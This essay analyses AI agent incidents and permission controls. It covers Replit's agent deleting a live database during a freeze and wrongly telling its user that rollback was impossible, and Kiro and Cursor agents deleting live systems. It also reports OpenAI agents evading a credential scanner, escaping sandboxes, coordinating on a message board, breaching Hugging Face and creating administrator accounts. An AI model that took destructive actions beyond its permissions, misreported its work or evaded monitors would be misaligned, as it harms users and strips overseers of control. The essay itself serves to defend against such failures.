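Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure applies to any coding agent that can reach a live system. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database. In December, Amazon's coding agent Kiro reportedly deleted the environment of a live cloud service. Neither accident involved an attacker, so better protection against prompt injection would not have prevented them.

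### Replit's deletion during a code freeze

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want, a practice known as vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was using Replit's agent to build an app for its members. According to SaaStr, the app's database held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles, which is consistent with the totals in Fortune (2025).

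Lemkin had declared a freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything without his permission, but around 18 July it deleted the database. It could do this because Replit then used a single database for both development and live data, which Lemkin hadn't realised. The agent later wrote, when asked to explain, that it had "panicked" when its queries returned nothing. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model produced the explanation after the event.

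SaaStr says the agent ignored eleven all-caps warnings about the freeze. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) gives the same number alongside a complaint about 4,000 records of invented people, so it isn't clear how many of the warnings concerned the freeze.

The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data because it had destroyed every version. He tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit had already documented that rollbacks covered database changes. Neon, which hosted Replit's databases at the time, explains that a rollback restores code and data from the same moment, and that users can preview the result first. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. If Lemkin had accepted the agent's answer, he might have given up on recoverable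 data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Within 72 hours he had announced separate development and live databases, simpler restoration, agent access to the documentation, and a planning-only mode. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the live database and gets a read-only copy instead. Changes to the structure of the development database reach the live one only when the owner publishes the app and approves them.

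That approval still matters because an owner who renames a table and doesn't confirm the rename when publishing will lose the data in it, according to Replit. The separation also took time to reach every app. Some older apps copied from other apps shared a database with the original until Replit shut those databases down in June 2026.

### An instruction and a read-only account

Lemkin's freeze was only a written instruction. It may have made a deletion less likely, but it couldn't block one that the agent's credential allowed.

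An enforced freeze would change the credential. Replit's databases run on PostgreSQL, a common database program. Suppose the agent logs in to the live database under a new account called "agent", and an administrator gives that account one permission:

```
GRANT SELECT ON ALL TABLES IN SCHEMA public TO agent;
```

"SELECT" allows reading. A new account starts with no rights over tables that belong to other accounts, so the agent can now read the customer records but can't change them. If it sends a command to delete them, PostgreSQL checks the account's permissions and returns an error, whether or not the user has warned the agent against deleting them.

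PostgreSQL always lets the owner of a table delete it, so the administrator must make sure that the agent's account owns no tables and that the agent cannot find the owner's password. A code freeze would need similar limits on editing files and publishing the app, but Lemkin had none available. On 20 July, he wrote that there was no way to enforce a code freeze in apps like Replit, and that the agent had broken the freeze again seconds later. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce one either.

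Instructions are still useful for guiding an agent's choices within its permissions, for example by telling it which of two designs the user prefers. They are also easy to change, whereas a read-only account blocks even corrections the user wants. But if a user has to repeat an order in capitals, they probably need to change a permission instead.

### The Kiro outage

AWS Cost Explorer shows customers what they are spending on Amazon's cloud. In mid-December 2025, the service was interrupted for 13 hours, according to four people cited in the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. They said engineers had let the coding agent Kiro make changes, and it had determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". Neither Amazon nor the newspaper has said what problem Kiro was meant to solve.

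Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them, with the same permissions. The engineers involved could make the changes without a second person's approval, which was normally required.

Amazon disputes the newspaper's interpretation and attributes the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can use). It says the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, did not affect computing, storage or databases, and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon calls the interruption brief but gives no duration, so the 13-hour figure comes only from the newspaper's sources. Neither account mentions lost data or explains how engineers restored the service.

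The newspaper also reported an earlier disruption involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon told the newspaper that both cases were user error and that the earlier one had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. The company later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

Amazon's explanation of the December outage is plausible. The engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and a role that can delete a live environment is dangerous whoever uses it. Kiro also asks for authorisation by default and lets users configure which actions it may take, as an AWS spokesperson said in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*.

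Amazon's further claim that this was "not an AI autonomy issue" is harder to accept, because the company hasn't said whether the engineer approved the deletion or had configured Kiro not to ask. If Kiro didn't ask, both its access and its autonomy contributed to the outage. AWS's own scoping matrix, published a month earlier, calls for a separate identity for any agent that acts without approval. An agent that uses an engineer's role also gets any access the engineer has by mistake.

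AWS has since added staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. The review requirement matters more, because engineers could evidently skip peer review before.

### A test task that deleted live data

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car rental businesses, had a similar accident on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, gave the company's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in staging, a test version of the company's system. When a credential didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

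The agent needed a Railway token to delete the volume, and it found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletion. The volume contained the live database, and the agent deleted it in nine seconds. The agent's written rules prohibited destructive commands, although the rule it quoted afterwards concerned git, a version control program, rather than storage. Crane concluded that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing".

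The company's backups disappeared with the volume. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent the next day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Crane says Railway offered no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab says it did offer them, but admits that the process for creating tokens made the broadest kind the easiest to choose.

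Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them. But the agent sent its command through the API, the interface for programs, which deleted volumes immediately. Railway has now added the same delay to the API. Crane reported the loss publicly within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have saved the data even though nobody had foreseen the mistake.

### Could a person have done the same?

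A person with the same permissions could have caused any of these accidents. An engineer with the misconfigured role could have deleted the Cost Explorer environment, and an employee who found Crane's token could have sent the same command to Railway.

Amazon adds that it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. The accidents alone can't refute this. Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week, so some outages would involve AI by coincidence. If agents made half of all changes and caused accidents at the same rate as people, they would be involved in about half of the accidents. A fair comparison needs the number of changes made with and without agents and the harm that followed, but Amazon has published neither.

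An agent may be more likely than a person with the same permissions to choose deletion. Abdelwahab argues that a person running a command knows why they are running it, whereas an agent works from an interpretation of its task, which can drift. Railway has a reason to emphasise the agent's role, since its own API carried out the deletion without a delay. But the argument fits what happened at PocketOS, where nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

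It may also apply to Kiro. Engineers often delete and recreate test environments because that can be quicker than finding a fault, and nobody depends on them. Doing this to an environment that customers are using is a serious mistake, though the command may look identical. An engineer on the Cost Explorer team would know which kind of environment it was, but an agent might lack that information unless somebody had provided it or the environment's name made it obvious.

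Speed mattered more in the steps before the deletions, since a computer deletes a volume just as quickly for a person. An employee at PocketOS would have had to search for a token, look up Railway's deletion command and copy in the volume's identifier, and could have reconsidered at each step. An agent can do all of this before its user notices that the plan has changed.

After deleting the database, Lemkin's agent gave him bad advice about the backups, which was a separate danger. A human colleague might also have been wrong about them, but would probably have asked someone or checked the manual. Abdelwahab says agents tend to keep going after a mistake and sometimes make it worse. The safest response is to stop the agent and check the recovery options without its help.

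### The accidents with three controls in place

The table estimates what would have changed if each company had used separate test and live systems, a second approver or a tested backup.

| Accident | Separate test and live systems | Second approver | Tested backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | The agent deletes only test data | Someone could refuse the deletion, if the agent has to wait for an answer | Lemkin already knows that rollback works |
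| Kiro | Engineers can rehearse the repair, but may still have to change the live service | A colleague could refuse to delete a live environment | A rehearsed rebuild might take less than 13 hours |
| PocketOS | No change, because the systems were already separate and the token reached both | Someone could refuse the deletion, if Railway's API waits for approval | The company finds out beforehand that deleting the volume also removes its backups |

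For Replit, separate test and production databases would have limited the damage most. Even if the agent had deleted everything it could reach, Lemkin would have lost only test data. A second approver would have been less dependable, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment rejected few dangerous commands. A tested backup would have made recovery quicker and less alarming, but Lemkin could still have lost anything added since the last checkpoint.

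Separate databases protect live data only if the agent has no credential for the live database. At PocketOS, the agent was working in the test system but found a token that also worked on the live system. The best single control would have been to limit that token to managing domains. The agent could still have found it and tried to delete the volume, but Railway would have rejected the request.

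Kiro is a harder case because the engineers may have needed to repair the live service itself. Of the three controls in the table, a second approver would probably have helped most, because requests to delete an environment that customers are using are rare enough that a colleague would probably read one. A role without permission to delete the environment would have been better still, because it would have worked even if the colleague approved the request without reading it. This remedy also follows most directly from Amazon's own diagnosis.

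Amazon's retail business later turned to second approvers too. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026, after a series of outages, a senior vice president planned to have more senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. A briefing note quoted in Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) listed new uses of generative AI that lacked fully established safeguards among the contributing factors. Amazon has said publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that its systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have, according to a later Fortune article (2026).

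Senior review can catch a problem that narrower permissions would not prevent. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, links one retail outage to inaccurate advice that an AI agent took from an old wiki. Even a read-only agent can contribute to an outage if an engineer follows its advice. But the reviewer would have to check the advice against a current source, and senior engineers have limited time for that.

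A tested backup is useful whichever of these controls fails. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, from the data engineering newsletter alexeyondata, describes an automated test for an online course platform. Each night, software restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a simple query to check that it works. It then stops the new database and keeps it until the next night's copy passes the same test. This confirms that the backup opens, but a query on one table can't confirm that every record is there. The backups also need to be out of the agent's reach, and PocketOS's weren't.

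## AI developers in 2026: outside systems reached, permissions withdrawn

In 2026, AI developers also had to withdraw permissions from their own agents, some of which had left test environments and reached other organisations' systems. A developer knows its models better than a customer such as Lemkin or Crane can, and decides what each model may do before anyone else uses it. OpenAI has published a detailed record of such decisions, including one restart that failed within about a day.

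### A long-running model, paused and restored

OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test in which the model found a way to train a small language model in fewer steps. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but the public benchmark's instructions were to post on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other entrants had already copied the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

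In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private answers to a problem. A scanner blocked the model's credential, so the model disguised it and tried again. OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time was no longer enough, because a series of steps that each looked acceptable could lead to a result nobody would approve.

OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions and gave users a clearer view of what the model had done. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue. Users may develop approval fatigue if the monitor raises many false alarms, and OpenAI says it has been tuning the system to interrupt less often.

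OpenAI tested the safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones, but it gives no counts. One miss was a command to stop every process that the model had permission to stop on its machine. The command did no harm because it timed out before it ran, but it looks more serious than "low severity" when judged by what it could have done.

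OpenAI then restored limited internal access. When it published its account on 20 July, it had seen no serious circumvention for several weeks. The next day, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test it had deliberately run without these safeguards.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model, could find and exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in sandboxes without internet access, but while looking for ways to pass the test, they got out through previously unknown flaws in a shared internal service. They then entered Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations, using further flaws and credentials that people had left exposed online. The research model, which OpenAI never meant to release, did most of the damage.

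| Where | What the agents reached | What investigators found unaffected |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 41 production servers, with full control of at least one; production credentials; some internal data; four private code repositories | No evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or apps; published software clean |
| OpenAI | Administrator access to part of its research infrastructure; 956 stored secrets | Customer data and products |
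| Other services | Four accounts on four services, two of them only to read | No evidence of wider impact on those services |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) attributes the figures of 41 servers and 956 secrets to OpenAI's own technical findings. The assurance about public models comes from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July while the company was still checking whether the intruders had reached customer data. That assurance covers only public material. Agents did change a private code repository, though nobody released the change.

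Greenblatt (2026), summarising an outside investigation, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board. OpenAI had meant most of them to work alone. The sandboxes gave little protection because they all connected to the same internal service, where the agents left messages for one another.

Some agents recognised the attack as unauthorised and refused to take part, but their refusal could not protect Hugging Face. If 99% of 1,200 agents had refused, 12 would still have gone ahead. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated over running unauthorised code, then continued after another agent posted "GO" on the board. It treated the message as permission, although the sender had no authority.

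The test made the problem worse by including tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These were 198 of the 898 tasks, but they made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI has since expanded training that rewards a model for stopping or asking for help when a task appears impossible.

OpenAI had also switched off protections that its customers' agents have. It removed the filters against hacking to measure what the models could do, which is a reasonable purpose. It is harder to see why OpenAI ran this test without its monitors, which read agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble. A monitor that only alerts staff need not lower the score of an agent that stays within its task. An unreleased and unusually persistent model therefore worked under fewer controls than a released one, which is close to the reverse of progressive autonomy.

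### A restart that lasted one day

OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. In late May, an internal team saw signs of the message board and of unauthorised internet access. On 27 June, a security tool flagged activity that responders traced to the same test, but on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the shared service.

According to OpenAI's technical report, staff took the service offline on 5 July and revoked the agents' credentials. That day and the next, they blocked the routes they knew about and restricted the requests agents could make. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. On 8 July, agents found another way onto the internet, and on 11 July one of them ran its first command on a Hugging Face server.

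Repairing a known flaw closes only one route, so to justify a restart, OpenAI also needed to know whether the agents could get out another way. No test could have ruled that out, but a trial with a few closely watched agents might well have found the new route, since the agents in the real test needed only about a day to find it. The leaders responsible for the response also didn't yet understand what the message board was for, so they were judging the repairs without knowing how the agents shared what they found.

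The revocation of credentials was also incomplete. On 19 July, agents using a different research model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. By 23 July, staff had reported that the whole family of research models was shut down, but on 29 July they found and stopped another version. To withdraw an agent's permissions, an organisation has to find every running copy of the agent and any accounts and keys it has made for itself.

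### Noticing and revoking in time

The agents needed less than 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. A company that reviewed its logs once a day could have missed the whole escalation. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 and 20 July, more than a week after the first command. By then Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and revoked the stolen credentials, so its response did more to contain the harm than OpenAI's.

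OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the breach until 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. An alarm about the agents' activity inside OpenAI had led to this discovery.

OpenAI has since set time limits for its response, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Even if both steps work, an agent could keep acting for about an hour after the monitors detect it. Responders now need a reason to let such activity continue, whereas on 27 June staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it.

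OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved the monitoring during its investigation using the same kinds of behaviour. An alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored models use, which gives developers some reason to apply it selectively.

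Detection can take far longer than it did at Hugging Face. In another incident that year, an AI agent gained access to a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, on 18 June. The government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. The developer may have noticed sooner, but officials had no reason to close the route or check which records were affected until they learned of the access.

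A limit on speed, like the procurement agent's daily payment cap, gives little protection if an intruder goes unnoticed for 84 days. If a portal let any account open 100 records an hour, an intruder could read 201,600 of them in that time. A fixed total that an employee has to renew, like the procurement agent's $30,000 allowance, would limit the loss even if nobody noticed the intruder.

OpenAI has been reviewing its agents' past activity since July. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The number is a poor measure of harm, since an incident could be minor, but it suggests that many outside organisations depended on OpenAI to tell them what its agents had done.

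### Pauses in August and September

After the breach, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then considered each type of work separately. It also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer.

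Pausing training made sense because training can teach the behaviour that permissions are meant to contain. OpenAI found that agents in one training run increasingly probed the systems around them, and that some received rewards after cheating. An agent rewarded for breaking a boundary may be more likely to try again in its next task.

Before work could resume, OpenAI required stronger sandboxes for code written by models. It redesigned network controls so that one compromised component would not give an agent internet access. It also began requiring monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol was trained or tested with tools. For Astra, its next major model, it monitored all tool use. As of 18 August, many types of work were still paused, and OpenAI was moving safety research to the new systems first. Successfully restarting one job did not automatically restart the others,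 which resembles AWS's advice to grant autonomy for one type of operation at a time.

OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). It had announced in August that it would first run smaller training jobs, test its safeguards and gather "more evidence of alignment", meaning that the model behaves as intended. It set no public threshold for that evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the results met a standard OpenAI had fixed in advance or one it chose after seeing them.

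OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with restrictions, after deciding that the model crossed the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Like ExxonMobil, OpenAI separated what a system can do from what it may do for a given user. But refusal is a weaker control than withholding a tool or credential, because it works only if the system recognises that a request is dangerous.

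On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and again paused training of its most capable models. A month earlier, it had described network controls meant to withstand the failure of any one component. A single error was still enough to give the model access, though those controls may not yet have covered all of OpenAI's work.

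OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Withholding a model before release avoids having to withdraw it from customers who have built products around it.

OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. By then it had blocked internet access from the training environments and assigned teams of its own agents to try to escape. In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, OpenAI says it used its strongest models for this. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the flaws they had used. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Brotli's source code had contained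 a fix since February, but at the time its maintainers had not released a new version.

These tests support a restart much better than the early July repairs did, because OpenAI attacked the new boundary before relying on it. Still, OpenAI concluded only that its agents had found no easy way onto the internet that they could also hide from the monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. A difficult route might remain, or one that the monitors would notice. A more capable model might also find a way out that today's strongest models missed, so OpenAI would need to repeat the tests for each new generation.

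### Misconfigured tests and a shared partner

Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed misconfigured tests. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic said on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during such tests, some of which dated back to April. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

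In a hacking test, the agent is told to attack a target. If a wrong setting connects the test to the internet, the agent may mistake a real company's server for part of the exercise. Training it to follow instructions more faithfully won't necessarily help, since the instruction is to break in. The network has to enforce the boundary, but one wrong setting can remove it.

Meta's and Google's cases involved the same testing partner. A company that specializes in hacking tests should be better at isolating them than a developer that runs them occasionally, but a mistake in its standard setup can affect every client at once. Two developers with separate security teams may therefore share a single point of failure without either knowing.

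A developer can reduce this dependence by running its own check of the boundary. Before each test, a program inside the sandbox could try to contact a harmless outside server that the developer owns, and the test would start only if the connection failed. The developer could also place its own network block around the partner's environment, managed by a different administrator, so that two people would have to make separate mistakes before an agent reached the internet.

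The partner also needs to be able to stop tests quickly. When one client discovers an escape, the partner should suspend every test that uses the same setup, including other companies' tests. A contract could require this and set a deadline for telling the other clients. Otherwise each developer might withdraw permission only after its own incident.

### Who judged the controls sufficient

OpenAI itself decided that its controls were good enough each time it restored permissions. What outsiders could learn, and when, varied.

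| Permission restored | Control added first | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use of the long-running model | Monitoring of whole sequences of actions | A published description, without counts of what the monitor caught or missed |
| Cyber tests, 7 July | Repairs to known flaws | Nothing before the restart; OpenAI described the repairs in August |
| Research work after the breach | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | A pilot review covered the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July |
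| Frontier training, 1 October | Offline environments and escape tests | OpenAI's account, published 22 days after the restart |

For the pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

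There are reasons for such limits. A detailed list of weaknesses could help an attacker, and developers worry that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. But neither concern explains why an evaluator could not confirm a repair in private and publish one sentence saying so.

METR and Redwood had more freedom to report on the breach. They published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its 37-page report (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). In the analysis, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

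Several readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on LessWrong, an online forum, argued that the investigation was not enough. One objected that the investigators could examine only 7 to 13 July and a fixed list of questions, which left out the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also could not run the model behind most of the attack. Another reader said the report was not independent, because OpenAI could remove passages and decide whether to invite the same people back. Others replied that OpenAI had planned for two days and twice let the investigators return for more data, and that a limited outside report was much better than none.

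The objection about dates and access matters most for deciding when to restore permissions. One week of logs can establish what the agents did, but finding out whether they would do it again with the new controls in place requires running the model. OpenAI had locked the research model away after the breach, which was a sensible precaution but also prevented such a test.

Cost is another obstacle. METR estimated that the investigation used about $400,000 worth of model time, which OpenAI paid for. The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 models to analyse it. One of those models had taken part in the attack, and the investigators found that an analysis agent had failed to make clear how deceptive one action was. Using another developer's model would have reduced the risk that the investigating agent shared the weaknesses of the agents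 it was examining.

METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models and study their training data. It has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

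Outsiders can also learn from how a company corrects itself. OpenAI added dated updates to its first report on the breach, including one about the four accounts on other services. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that dated corrections preserve what an organisation knew at the time and what changed. They help readers judge a decision to restart by showing what the company had not yet discovered when it decided.

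### A safety case before training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have a safety case before beginning a frontier training run. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It sets out the developer's claims, the evidence for each claim and the assumptions the argument depends on.

The timing of the Hugging Face incident supports the idea. Agents first gained unauthorised internet access in May, during training. The research model was never meant for release, so a safety review held just before release would never have examined it. If a model can use tools during training, then training is a form of deployment, and the developer has to decide before the run starts what the model may reach.

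In a safety case for the October restart, OpenAI might have claimed that agents could not reach the internet without staff noticing and stopping them in time. The escape tests would support part of that claim. OpenAI would also need to show how often its monitors miss an escape attempt, how long staff take to respond and whether a shutdown stops every copy of the model. It would have to list its assumptions too, such as that the sandbox software has no other unknown flaws.

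Making a safety case is harder for a model that does not exist yet, because the developer can test the sandbox but not the finished model's behaviour. In August, OpenAI chose to run smaller training jobs first. That helps if larger models behave like smaller ones, but the long-running model's greater persistence had already produced failures that OpenAI's existing tests did not capture. A developer could instead train a model in stages, making a new decision whenever its abilities exceeded those the safety case had covered.

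Developers and their critics are likely to disagree mainly about who accepts a safety case. OpenAI said in August that it required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, so a safety case could be a more formal version of its own review. Critics of the Hugging Face investigation had objected to that kind of control by the developer. One wanted a neutral body with the access and editorial independence of the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and suggested that legislation might have to require it for serious incidents. If the same developer writes a safety case, accepts it and decides which parts to publish, outsiders would know more about its reasoning but would still have to trust its judgement.

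A safety case would limit permissions more effectively if it also stated when it stopped applying. Suppose the case for a training run depended on the model having no internet access. If a configuration error then connected the model to the internet, as happened on 20 September, the case would lapse and the run would stop automatically. Staff would have to justify restarting it, possibly to an outside evaluator, instead of deciding during the incident whether the breach was serious enough to interrupt expensive work.
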